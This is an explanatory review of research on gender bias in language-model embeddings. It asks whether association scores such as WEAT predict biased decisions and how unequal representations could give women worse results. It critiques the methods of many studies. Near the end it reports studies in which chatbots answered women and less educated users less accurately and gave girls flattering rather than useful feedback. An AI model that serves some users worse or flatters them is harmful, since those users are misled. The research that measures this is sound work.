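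Grammar can also affect stability. When a language has separate female and male forms of a word, as with Dutch job titles, each form occurs less often than a shared word would. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) reports that languages without gender systems tend to have more stable embeddings, and suggests that one reason is the larger number of word forms in gendered languages. If female forms are rarer, they should be less stable than male forms, but a comparison between languages cannot confirm that.

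### Conversational words in an OpenAI model

Teleki, Dong and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit claim about unequal stability in a current model. In *Masculine Defaults via Gendered Discourse in Podcasts and Large Language Models*, they conclude that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large has a more stable and robust representation of masculine words than of feminine ones. They chose the words by searching 15,117 podcast episodes for groups of conversational words that were more common in episodes where software identified more female or more male speech in the first 30 seconds. The feminine list includes "like", "really" and "feel", and the masculine list includes "going", "get" and "yeah", so the words are not gendered in meaning.

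Their Discourse Word-Embedding Association Test (D-WEAT) works as follows:

1. Sample 100 podcasts that open with women's speech and 100 that open with men's, and take three passages of three sentences from each.
2. In the women's passages, replace each word from the feminine list with a random word from the masculine list. In the men's passages, do the reverse.
3. Embed the original passage s and the altered passage s′. Add up the cosines of each with eight female terms, and subtract the original's total from the altered passage's. The result, Δ_w, is the movement towards women. Do the same with eight male terms to get Δ_m.
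4. Count whether the passage moved more towards the female or the male terms. If it moved away from both, count the set it moved away from less.

Among passages with at least six replacements, about 73% of the women's and 70% of the men's moved towards the male terms. Teleki and colleagues interpret the slightly higher figure for women's passages as evidence that masculine words are represented more stably.

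The figures do not support that conclusion. D-WEAT records only the direction in which a passage moves, not the distance, so it does not measure stability. The difference of three percentage points is also smaller than its standard error, which would be nearly four points even with all 300 passages in each group. Requiring six replacements leaves fewer passages than that.

The direction of movement is also puzzling, because inserting feminine words should move the men's passages towards the female terms if those words carry gender. Most passages moved the other way, and none of the few with nine or more replacements moved towards the female terms. Random replacement often makes a sentence ungrammatical, and garbled text may lie closer to the male terms in this model. One of the inserted words is "people", which could also bring a passage closer to words for men if the model shares the association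 that Bailey and colleagues found.

When a passage moves away from both sets of terms, the printed scoring formula credits the set it moved away from more, which is the opposite of the paper's description. If the code follows the formula, some passages count for the wrong gender. Teleki and colleagues report a similar result for Llama embeddings, but they used the same method.

A modified version could test the claim properly by using the same passages for both lists, choosing replacements that fit the grammar and match the originals in frequency, and measuring the distance 1 − cos(s, s′) for each passage. Replacing the same number of neutral words would show how far any such edit moves a passage. To compare gendered vocabularies, the tester could apply the same procedure to misspelled or rephrased versions of passages that differ only in whether they are about women or men.

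## Whether the association score predicts biased behaviour

A model's association score, high or low, does not reliably predict whether the model will make biased decisions. Most experiments that measured both found a weak relationship or none. The relationship was stronger when both measurements covered the same stereotype, model and kind of text, but testers rarely run WEAT that way.

### Correlations and interventions

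Researchers test whether association scores predict biased behaviour in two ways. In a correlational study, they measure associations and behaviour in many models, or for many occupations in one model, and check whether the two rise and fall together. In an intervention, they change the embeddings and check whether the model's decisions change too. A correlation is enough for prediction, but it doesn't show that lowering a model's score would make its behaviour less biased. Only an intervention can show that the association causes the behaviour.

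Association scores may correlate with biased behaviour across models or across occupations within one model, and either correlation can exist without the other. A correlation across models would help a buyer choose the less biased of two products, while one across occupations would only help a tester decide which occupations to examine.

Noise in the measurements hides part of any relationship. Let ρ be the true correlation, and let R_x and R_y be the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each one's variation that isn't noise. Then

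expected correlation = ρ × √(R_x × R_y)

If two measures have a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation would be only about 0.33. Association scores often change with the word list, so some of the low correlations below may be due to poor measurement. Testers still have to make predictions from the same noisy scores.

### Altering static embeddings

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran the first large intervention in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, then made them more or less biased in two ways. One was to remove up to 5% of the training text, so that stereotyped pairings such as "she" with "housekeeper" became rarer or more common. The other was to move the finished vectors for such words further apart or closer together. After each change, they recomputed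 the WEAT effect sizes and trained a new system on the altered embeddings.

Some of these systems did coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased system makes more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does. Other systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. For every system, the researchers measured gaps in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

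Only coreference with word2vec showed a clear positive correlation between WEAT and the gaps, and it was moderate. The same task with fastText showed none. English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation. For recall, the correlation was moderately positive when the vectors were moved and moderately negative when the training text was changed, so the two cancelled out. In Spanish, no condition produced a positive correlation for gender.

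The hate speech results are not very surprising, because a link between women and family words has little to do with recognising abuse. The failure of fastText on the coreference test is more serious, because that test is about occupations, which are close to the words in the careers test. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that fastText is harder to alter predictably because it builds each word's vector partly from fragments that other words share.

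The choice of embedding method could reverse the gap. Before any alteration, the English system was 10 points more precise for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women when it used fastText, but 4 points less precise when it used word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in removing bias from models, although they consider it a good tool for describing human texts.

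### Comparing 19 language models

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to test whether models that score as more biased on an intrinsic measure are also more biased in use. The two intrinsic measures, CEAT (the version of WEAT that samples real sentences) and the log-probability score, measured how closely the models associated groups of people with pleasant or unpleasant words. The researchers then repeated CEAT with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words to match the behaviour being tested more closely.

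The table shows the correlations for gender.

| Behaviour | CEAT, pleasant and unpleasant words | CEAT, toxic and non-toxic words | Log-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms when detecting toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| False alarms when detecting hate speech | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.91 | −0.28 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | −0.46 | 0.54 |

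Matching the words to the behaviour raised the correlation with toxic text from 0.21 to 0.91, the best result in the table. The improvement did not extend to race, where the same change left the correlation at 0.41. For the two detection tasks, the correlations for gender stayed close to zero.

The estimates are also imprecise. Seven of the models were unsuitable for generating text, so the last two rows cover only 12. With 12 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.21 runs from about −0.41 to 0.70. The study therefore doesn't support using CEAT to rank models, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship.

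Two features of the design may have weakened the correlations. Cao and colleagues summarised each model by the variance of its scores across groups. With two groups, the variance depends only on the size of the gap between their scores, so a model that favours women can get the same value as one that favours men. The behaviour measures also depend on settings unrelated to the embeddings. In one check on GPT-2, raising the temperature, which makes the generated text more random, increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%.

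### What fine-tuning overwrites

Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether the original model's stereotypes survive this step. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Bias in Bios, a collection of more than 400,000 online biographies, to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. They measured the original model's bias using the log-probability score for "she" and "he" with each occupation, rather than WEAT. They measured the fine-tuned model's behaviour by dividing the share of women's biographies it classified correctly by the share for men.

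Across the 28 occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.43, but this correlation alone does not show that the stereotypes carry over. When Steed and colleagues altered the original model, the classifier's behaviour hardly changed. After a debiasing method had reduced the pronoun bias, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon who was male as one who was female. A model with no pre-training, which could not have inherited any stereotypes, had gaps that correlated at 0.93 with those of the pre-trained model.

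The association and the behaviour probably resemble each other because they share a cause, not because one produces the other. Nurses, for example, are mostly women in both RoBERTa's pretraining text and the biographies. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women's biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's accuracy. A large reduction in the original model's bias, of the size that debiasing achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. The association could still help predict which occupations will show a gap, but reducing it would not close the gap.

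Steed and colleagues also balanced the number of women and men in each occupation in the biographies, but the gaps barely changed, perhaps because the sentences about women and men still differed in other ways.

These results may not apply to a chat model that a company uses through prompts alone. Further training on hundreds of thousands of examples gives a model ample opportunity to learn new stereotypes or overwrite old ones. Without that training, the associations the model learned earlier may matter more.

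### Low scores that hide the bias

An intervention is informative only if it removes the association. According to *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that several debiasing methods for static embeddings left most of the bias hidden in the vectors.

The geometry shows how this can happen. A common method finds a gender direction g of length 1 and subtracts each word's component along it:

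w′ = w − (w · g)g

If g is the direction onto which WEAT projects words, every altered word has an association score of zero. But "nurse" may still lie close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" and far from "surgeon", because those similarities also depend on other directions. A system that learns from the vectors can use these neighbours to recover the stereotype.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of this problem and chose methods that do rearrange a word's neighbours. Steed and colleagues debiased by subtracting projections, so hidden bias could explain why their method failed, but not their result for the model with no pre-training.

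Bias can also stay hidden in a fine-tuned model. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* trained RoBERTa on the same biographies and measured how strongly the model's gender gaps correlated with the share of women in each occupation. With the original data, the correlation was 0.76. Removing biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men lowered it to 0.32. The researchers then froze the language model and retrained only the final layer, which picks the occupation, on the original data. The correlation rose to 0.70.

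CEAT detected none of this. Its score was 0.22 for both the model trained on the original data and the one trained on balanced data.

### Better measures and closer data

The same study provides some support for intrinsic measures. It compared CEAT with a probe that predicts gender from the model's vectors. The probe's score, called compression, measures how much the vectors shorten a description of the gender labels. A higher score means that gender is easier to extract. The researchers fine-tuned many versions of RoBERTa with different debiasing strategies and random seeds. The table shows how much of the variation in behaviour each measure explained (R²).

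| Task and behaviour | Compression | CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference: accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| The same, after retraining the final layer | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Occupations: total gap in correct classifications | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| The same, after retraining the final layer | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Compression predicted biased behaviour far better than CEAT did on coreference. On occupations, it became useful only after retraining had brought the hidden bias back. It is therefore better at showing how a model could behave after further training than at predicting how it behaves now.

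The R² of 0.82 probably exaggerates how closely compression tracks behaviour. The coreference models fall into two groups. Those trained on extra sentences with the genders swapped had compression values of about 1.5 and accuracy gaps of about 2.4 points, while the others had values of about 2.0 and gaps of about 7 points. Two well-separated groups produce a high R² even if the measure doesn't predict differences within each group. CEAT also ranked the two groups correctly, with average scores of 0.25 and 0.27 for the models trained on swapped sentences and 0.31 and 0.35 for the others.

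Compression had another advantage, because the researchers computed it on the same texts as the behaviour. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, tested how much this mattered. For one measure of bias in the occupation task, compression explained 57% of the variation when computed on the biographies, but only 2.5% when computed on sentences from a coreference test. The models and the behaviour were the same in both cases. WEAT and CEAT have the same disadvantage, because they normally use general word lists and unrelated sentences.

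The definition of biased behaviour can matter just as much. Orgad and Belinkov compared gaps in precision with the share of women in each occupation and found a correlation of 0.71 on the original test data. After they balanced the numbers of women and men in the test data, the correlation was −0.89, so no association score could have predicted both results. They recommend reporting several measures of behaviour or explaining which harm the chosen measure represents. About a third of the 36 debiasing papers they reviewed did not measure behaviour.

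### Decisions by chat models

Many companies don't let outsiders see their chat models' vectors. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore designed a word-association test that works through prompts. The model gets a list of words and has to write one of two group labels, such as "boy" or "girl", next to each. The score is

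bias = (share of the words given to group a that fit its stereotype) + (share of the words given to group b that fit its stereotype) − 1

The association score ranges from −1 to 1. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models for decisions on related topics. In one prompt, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give the management workshop to Ben. Across eight models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, decisions followed the stereotype more often than expected by chance, though less strongly than the word associations did.

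The researchers also computed WEAT scores with two OpenAI embedding models, because they had no access to GPT-4's own vectors. These scores correlated with GPT-4's word-association scores at 0.36 across individual prompts and at 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 means that they rank two randomly chosen prompts in the same order about 62% of the time, and a correlation of 0.72 means that they do so for two stereotypes about 76% of the time. The embeddings were more useful for identifying topics than particular prompts.

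Both measures were related to GPT-4's decisions, but the prompted test predicted them better. A one-point increase in its score, the distance from no bias to the maximum, multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. That would raise a probability of 50% to 73%.

The comparison gives the prompted test an advantage. GPT-4 completed the word list and made the decision in a single prompt, so its list was already in the text when it decided. After pairing Julia with "wedding", it may have continued the pattern. The embedding scores also came from models other than GPT-4, so Bai and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama3-Chat-8B with the model's own vectors. The two sets of scores agreed after averaging but not for individual prompts, and the prompted test was still the better predictor. Scores from the middle layers agreed best with the prompted scores, which is another reason not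 to rely on the final layer.

GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it considered one person at a time than when it chose between two. A model could therefore look fair when it rates applicants separately but still favour men when it compares a woman with a man.

### First names and predicted occupations

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, measured both vectors and behaviour in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They took biographies from Bias in Bios, inserted each of 470 first names in turn and asked the model for the person's occupation. Only the name changed, so any difference in the answers came from the name. Llama recognised pastors less often when the name was more feminine (a correlation of −0.55) and dietitians more often (0.68).

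They also projected each name's vector onto a gender direction, which they derived from nine word pairs such as she/he. For each occupation, they calculated the correlation between this projection and the probability the model gave to the right answer. Across the 28 occupations, these internal correlations correlated with the behavioural ones at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral.

These are among the highest figures for recent models, but they overstate how well the vectors alone predict behaviour, because the internal measure includes the model's output probabilities. The behavioural measure relates correct answers to how feminine a name is in US records, and the internal measure relates the probability of a correct answer to how feminine the name is in the model. Since the two versions of femininity are strongly correlated, some agreement between the measures was almost inevitable. A stricter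 test would predict the gap for "pastor" from the vectors of "pastor" and the names, without using any answers.

Even with this advantage, the internal measure missed biased behaviour for some occupations, including "nurse" and "journalist", and wrongly indicated it for others, including "physician" and "accountant". Missing "nurse" is serious because the word carries one of the strongest gender stereotypes in most association tests. An and colleagues conclude that detecting bias from such vectors remains difficult.

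They also found that mentioning a mostly female occupation moved a name's vector towards the female side, particularly for names that both women and men have. A name's association score in neutral sentences may therefore differ from its score in a nurse's CV.

### Does instruction tuning strengthen the link?

*Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) compared projections of language models' embeddings with what the models wrote, across seven categories of stereotypes about women. The correlation was stronger for Llama-2-7b-Chat (0.55, p = 0.0008) than for BERT, an older model (0.39, p = 0.054). The version of Llama 2 without chat training gave intermediate and inconsistent results.

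A correlation of 0.55 means that the embeddings account for about 30% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 15% for BERT. But the p-values imply only about 34 test items for the chat model and 25 for BERT, too few for the difference between the two correlations to be reliable. The tasks also differed, since BERT filled in blanks while the Llama models continued stories. The result is compatible with Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem's suggestion that training a model to follow instructions goes with closer agreement between its embeddings and its outputs, but it can't establish this.

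### The recruitment study

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports both association tests and hiring experiments. The effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 between "agentic" and "communal" job postings come from two embedding models, while the hiring experiments used six chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each chat model played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend each posting to a candidate. The only background given about the candidate was gender.

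| Candidate | Agentic postings | Communal postings |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The difference in scores between agentic and communal job postings was significant for women but not for men. The paper describes this as a penalty for women under agentic language, but women scored only 0.13 points below men for agentic postings and 0.42 points above them for communal ones. The larger effect was therefore a preference for women in communal jobs, which could still cause allocational harm if those jobs pay less.

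The paper calls the association test "indirect representational evidence" because the embedding models did not make the recommendations. The association scores come from two embedding models and the recommendations from six chat models, so the two measures can't be paired and correlated. The results show that a stereotype appears in both the embeddings and the recommendations, but not that a stronger association goes with a larger gap in recommendations.

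Some of the study's results are evidence against a close link between the association score and biased behaviour. The effect sizes for job titles alone were 1.42 and 1.45, at the top of the range. Yet when the recruiter models saw only the titles, the difference between agentic and communal postings disappeared for both genders. When they saw only the descriptions, the difference remained significant for women, although descriptions in Gemma-embedding had the lowest effect size of all, 1.01.

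The results also depended on the task. When the same six models played a job seeker and rated their own interest in a posting, female personas gave agentic and communal postings almost the same scores, 8.35 and 8.47. A posting's association with male terms in the embedding models doesn't change with the chat model's role, so it can't predict both results.

A direct test would use vectors from the six chat models themselves. For each of the 40 postings, a tester would compute the association score and the difference between the recommendations for a woman and for a man, then correlate the two within each model. The tester could also rewrite a posting to change its score, keeping the duties and pay the same, and check whether the difference in recommendations changes.

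### Why associations can outlast post-training

After pre-training, developers train chat models further, partly to stop them from giving offensive or prejudiced answers. This post-training usually rewards good outputs, so a model can improve by changing how its last steps use a stereotype, without losing the stereotype itself.

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* reports an experiment in which researchers froze RoBERTa and trained only a classification layer on top of it, using balanced biographies. The classifier's gender bias fell, even though the vectors it received had not changed. An association test on those vectors would therefore have given the same score for the more biased and the less biased classifier.

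Something similar may happen in chat models. GPT-4 chose "not enough info" for 98% of the ambiguous questions in a standard bias benchmark, but it still assigned workshops and school subjects by gender. Post-training seems to have changed its answers more on questions that are obviously about prejudice than on less obvious ones. Bai and colleagues did not examine GPT-4's vectors, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

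Post-training can also counteract the association in a model's outputs. *More of the Same* (2025) reports that newer models represent women within occupations more than research on older models and word embeddings would suggest, and gives deliberate intervention by the companies as a possible reason. A tester who found a link between men and engineering in such a model's embeddings might wrongly predict that most engineers in its stories would be men.

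### Using a score as a warning

A tester can reasonably use an association score to decide what to examine first. If a model's vectors link leadership words with men much more strongly than they link other words with men, it makes sense to test promotion decisions before less affected topics. The best support for this use is the correlation of 0.72 across stereotypes, which came from proxy embeddings and an older chat model. A strong association deserves more weight if the vectors come from the model that will make the decisions, the sentences resemble its real inputs, and the result holds with a different word list.

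A model with a low association score still needs behavioural tests, because the word lists may miss the relevant stereotype, the task may introduce new ones, and debiasing may have lowered the score without removing the gender information. The comparison of 19 models found no dependable relationship between association scores and biased behaviour for gender, so a lower effect size is not a good reason for a company to choose one model over another.

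Developers should not treat a falling score as proof that a fix has worked. They should compare decisions before and after the fix on pairs of inputs that differ only in gender, as An and colleagues did with names. If they will later retrain the model for another task, they should also retrain its final layer on ordinary data and repeat the comparison, because this test revealed the hidden bias in RoBERTa.

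## How unequal representations could produce worse performance for one group

A system can serve women worse than men without making stereotyped decisions. For example, if a hospital's program misses more heart attacks in women's notes than in men's, women get worse service regardless of what the program associates with either gender. Worse service means more errors or poorer answers for one group, so testers need a standard of quality to measure it. However, a stereotyped decision, such as assigning the management workshop to Ben rather than Julia, may have no right answer to compare it with.

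In machine translation, a stereotyped output can also be an error. Google Translate's "He is a doctor" was a stereotyped guess but not clearly an error, because the Turkish original did not give the doctor's gender. If a program translates "The doctor finished her shift" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor", the translation is both stereotyped and wrong. A program that gets the gender wrong more often for women than for men performs worse on sentences about women. Testers can count these errors without looking at embeddings.

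A system may perform worse on texts about women, as the hospital's program does, or give worse answers to women who use it. Unequal embeddings could contribute to either problem if vectors are noisier or shifted, or if the system handles unusual wording less well.

### Noisier vectors and more errors

Suppose a classifier reads a patient's notes and decides whether the patient has a certain disease. It turns each set of notes into one number and answers "yes" if the number is above zero. Without noise, every patient with the disease would score 1 and every patient without it would score −1, so the margin to the decision boundary is 1. Now suppose the vectors add normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for men and 0.7 for women. Then

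error rate = Φ(−margin / noise)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The error rate is Φ(−2), or 2.3%, for men and Φ(−1.43), or 7.7%, for women. The average scores are the same for both genders, so a comparison of average associations would find no difference, yet women get more than three times as many wrong answers.

The size of the gap depends on how difficult the cases are.

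| Margin | Error rate with noise of 0.5 | Error rate with noise of 0.7 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30.9% | 36.0% | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 23.8% | 7.9 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.7% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 0.2 |

With a large margin, the classifier is almost always right for both groups, so an easy benchmark can hide a real difference in noise.

The example assumes noise that varies from one patient to the next, which corresponds to poor robustness. Poor stability instead produces an error that is the same for every patient, because a static embedding's vector for "she" is fixed once training has finished. Suppose this error lowers all women's scores by 0.3, while the noise is 0.5 for everyone. The classifier then misses Φ(−0.7/0.5), or 8.1%, of the women who have the disease, but gives false alarms for only 0.5% of those who don't. Another training run might raise women's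 scores by 0.3 and swap these two figures. If half of the women have the disease, their average error rate is 4.3% in both models, compared with 2.3% for men, but their scores show no shift when averaged over the two runs. A tester therefore has to measure errors in each trained model separately, and count missed cases apart from false alarms.

Unequal noise does not always lead to unequal errors. If the patient's gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis, the classifier may learn to give the vector for "she" almost no weight. Hospital notes also contain hundreds of other words that can outweigh one noisy vector. There is very little direct evidence that women's words have noisier vectors in current models.

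### Shifted vectors and search rankings

Embedding search ranks documents by their cosine similarity to the query, so a small shift in similarity can change the order of the results. *The Severe Gender & Racial Bias In Embedding Search*, from the news-monitoring GDELT Project, reports that the query "ceo" has cosines of 0.636 to 0.659 with male words such as "he" and "man", and 0.589 to 0.624 with female words such as "she" and "woman". The lowest male figure in its printed list, however, is 0.644. It identifies the model only as "a well-known LLM embedding model", so nobody can repeat the test or tell whether the result applies to a current product.

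Single words are a poor guide to search results, so GDELT also wrote six short passages about a chief executive, once with male pronouns and once with female pronouns. The male version scored higher in all six pairs, by 0.010 to 0.023. When GDELT ranked the twelve passages together, the top three were all about men, and the male versions had an average rank of 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the female versions.

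The gap within each pair was much smaller than the gap of 0.054 between "he" and "she", but it still changed the ranking because the passages were so similar. The six male versions differed by at most 0.048. In a real archive, a female pronoun would move an article down only past articles with almost the same score. Whether that matters depends on the spread of the scores and how many results the user sees.

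Suppose an archive has equal numbers of equally relevant articles about women and men. Suppose also that the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the average for women is 0.018 lower, which is about the average gap in GDELT's pairs. Articles about women would then make up about 35% of the top tenth of the ranking and 27% of the top hundredth. With a standard deviation of 0.10, they would make up 38% of the top hundredth. A small shift in scores therefore reduces women's share most when only a small fraction of the articles is selected.

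The search engine would also have to rank by embeddings alone, without keyword matches or a second model to reorder the top results, and the gap would have to persist in longer queries such as "chief executives of chip companies". Because GDELT used only CEO passages, its results do not show whether the female versions would score lower whatever the query, which would point to a general offset rather than a stereotype. The single-word results suggest that the direction of the gap depends on the topic, since "nurse" was closer to "woman" (0.664) than to "man" (0.625).

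Résumé screening provides evidence from a more realistic task. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) describes a University of Washington study that ran 27 screening tests with three language models and nine occupations. The models selected women's and men's names at equal rates in only 37% of the tests. This suggests that names can change who gets selected, though the figure doesn't show the direction or size of the differences.

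### Unusual wording

A model has fewer examples of rare wording to learn from, so it may misunderstand a request with uncommon phrasing. Tokenization can make this worse, particularly for minority languages and groups, according to *Bias in Large Language Models*, a review by Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026). They cite a 2024 study by Ovalle and others, which found that one widely used method of splitting words significantly affects how often models misgender people.

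Wording can also change a model's answers even if the model doesn't infer who is asking. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) translated requests for advice into African American Vernacular English. When they asked OLMo2-7B to guess the users' race, it never answered "Black" for these prompts, but it recommended salaries about 8% lower than for the same requests in standard English. The job, location and experience were the same, so this is worse advice for anyone who relies on it in a negotiation.

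This mechanism is less plausible for gender than for dialect, because women and men who speak the same variety of English use mostly the same words and grammar, and differ in how often they use certain expressions. The most likely exception is rare first names.

### Errors in clinical predictions

Clinical prediction is a good test of the first route because the patient's record usually contains the right answer. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a version of BERT on about two million notes from a Boston hospital. They froze the model and trained classifiers on its vectors for 57 tasks, such as predicting death in hospital and detecting kidney disease. The classifiers also received each patient's age and several illness severity scores.

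For each task, they compared groups of patients on three measures: the share of positive predictions, recall, and specificity, which is the share of patients without the condition whom the classifier correctly rules out. They found significant gaps on all three measures by gender, language, ethnicity and type of insurance. The gaps often favoured the majority group, which for gender was men, at about 55% of patients.

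Not all of these gaps are errors. If a disease is more common among men, a perfect classifier gives men more positive predictions. With 57 tasks and 95% confidence intervals, about three gaps per measure would appear significant by chance even if there were no real differences. Gaps in recall and specificity are better evidence of worse performance for one group, but they can arise when doctors write less informative notes about women, even if the model represents every note equally well.

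Zhang and colleagues examined the language model using the log-probability score, which measured how strongly it linked medical text with each gender. The score measures association, not noise, so it can't show whether the vectors of women's notes were less reliable. They also tried to remove information about patients' groups by training the model against a second model that predicted the group from the vectors, but the number of significant gaps hardly fell. This is to be expected if the gaps come from missing or noisy information about some patients, because hiding a patient's gender does not supply the missing information.

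Other clinical studies measure associations in embeddings but don't measure errors. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) compared two models on mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits. Both models associated these terms with gender, and some of the associations conflicted with the medical literature. The researchers conclude that such associations might cause harm in later applications, but they did not test whether performance suffered.

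### Retraining embeddings on trials with more women

In *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, Agmon, Gillis and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing a causal link by changing the embeddings and measuring the effect on predictions for women. They started from the observation that medical research often includes too few women. For example, women made up 51% of patients with liver cirrhosis in a large Israeli health database, but only 30% of participants in trials that mentioned the disease.

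They trained static embeddings of medical concepts on 16,772 abstracts of clinical trials. In the standard version, each abstract appeared once. In the other version, they repeated each abstract according to the number of women in the trial:

| Women in the trial | Copies of the abstract |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 |
| 11 to 100 | 10 |
| More than 100 | 20 |

They then used both sets of embeddings to predict which diseases tend to occur together in women. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random true case above a random false one, rose from 0.81 to 0.86. It rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for predicting whether women would return to intensive care. The average error in predicting how long women would stay in hospital fell by about 1.5%. All three improvements were statistically significant.

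The new embeddings were significantly better for 77 of 265 diseases and significantly worse for two. But the improvement may have little to do with gender. Trials with more than 100 women tend to be large, and large trials may provide better information about both sexes. Repeating abstracts up to 20 times also gives the training method more passes over the same text, which could help with such a small collection.

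One of Agmon and colleagues' results supports this more general explanation. They grouped diseases by how far the share of women in trials differed from the share among patients, and the new embeddings did better in every group. If the embeddings improved because they corrected the shortage of women, the benefit should be concentrated in diseases where women were underrepresented. Repeating abstracts according to the total number of participants, or the number of men, would help separate the explanations.

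The experiment also tests embeddings of diseases and treatments, not gendered words. It measures how useful the vectors are for predictions about women, but not how stable they are.

### Poorer answers for women who use chatbots

A multiple-choice test can show whether a chatbot makes more mistakes for one group of users. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science, with a short biography of the user before each question.

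With biographies of highly educated people from the United States, Iran and China, Claude Opus was less accurate for women than for men on the questions about misconceptions. With biographies of less educated people, it was less accurate for women on both sets of questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no such gender gap for GPT-4 or Llama 3, so the problem may be specific to Claude Opus, which is now an old model. They measured only the models' answers, not their embeddings, and the gap could come from post-training. For instance, they suggest that human raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own beliefs.

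Feedback on schoolwork has a clearer purpose than most chatbot replies, although it has no answer key. WIA Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism* (2026) describes a Stanford-led experiment with four language models and 600 essays by middle school students. The models reviewed each essay once without information about the writer and 12 more times with details such as race, gender and motivation. Essays labeled as written by girls received more praise and less constructive criticism. If the criticism would have helped the student improve, leaving it out makes the feedback worse, even though it is friendlier. The experiment compared the feedback and did not trace the difference to embeddings.

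### Is a less formal reply a worse one?

Users may also signal their gender through the way they write. In the Johns Hopkins study *It's How You Ask*, Katherine Van Koevering and Anjalie Field had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for writing help (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters) in two styles. The woman-associated style had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we"). The man-associated style was more direct. They then compared how GPT-4 and small or medium-sized Llama, Gemma and Mistral models replied to the two styles.

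Requests in the woman-associated style generally led to simpler and less formal replies, especially for emails and job applications. The table shows averages for GPT-4. The formality figures come from the main experiment, and the others come from a repeat of it in which each request also included a name for the sign-off.

| Measure | Emails, woman-associated style | Emails, man-associated style | Job applications, woman-associated style | Job applications, man-associated style |
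|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.0 | 51.4 | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| School grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Number of words | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 |

The differences in the first three rows are significant but small, at less than half a school grade. The differences in length are not significant. For the difference in formality in resignation letters, the paper's text gives a p-value of 0.033, but its table gives 0.239.

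Whether simpler writing is worse depends on the document. A slightly easier-to-read email may be better, but a less formal job application could keep the applicant from getting an interview. Field told Dunham that colleagues will judge a person who sends them such a reply. Testing whether the simpler documents are worse would require readers who don't know how the documents were made.

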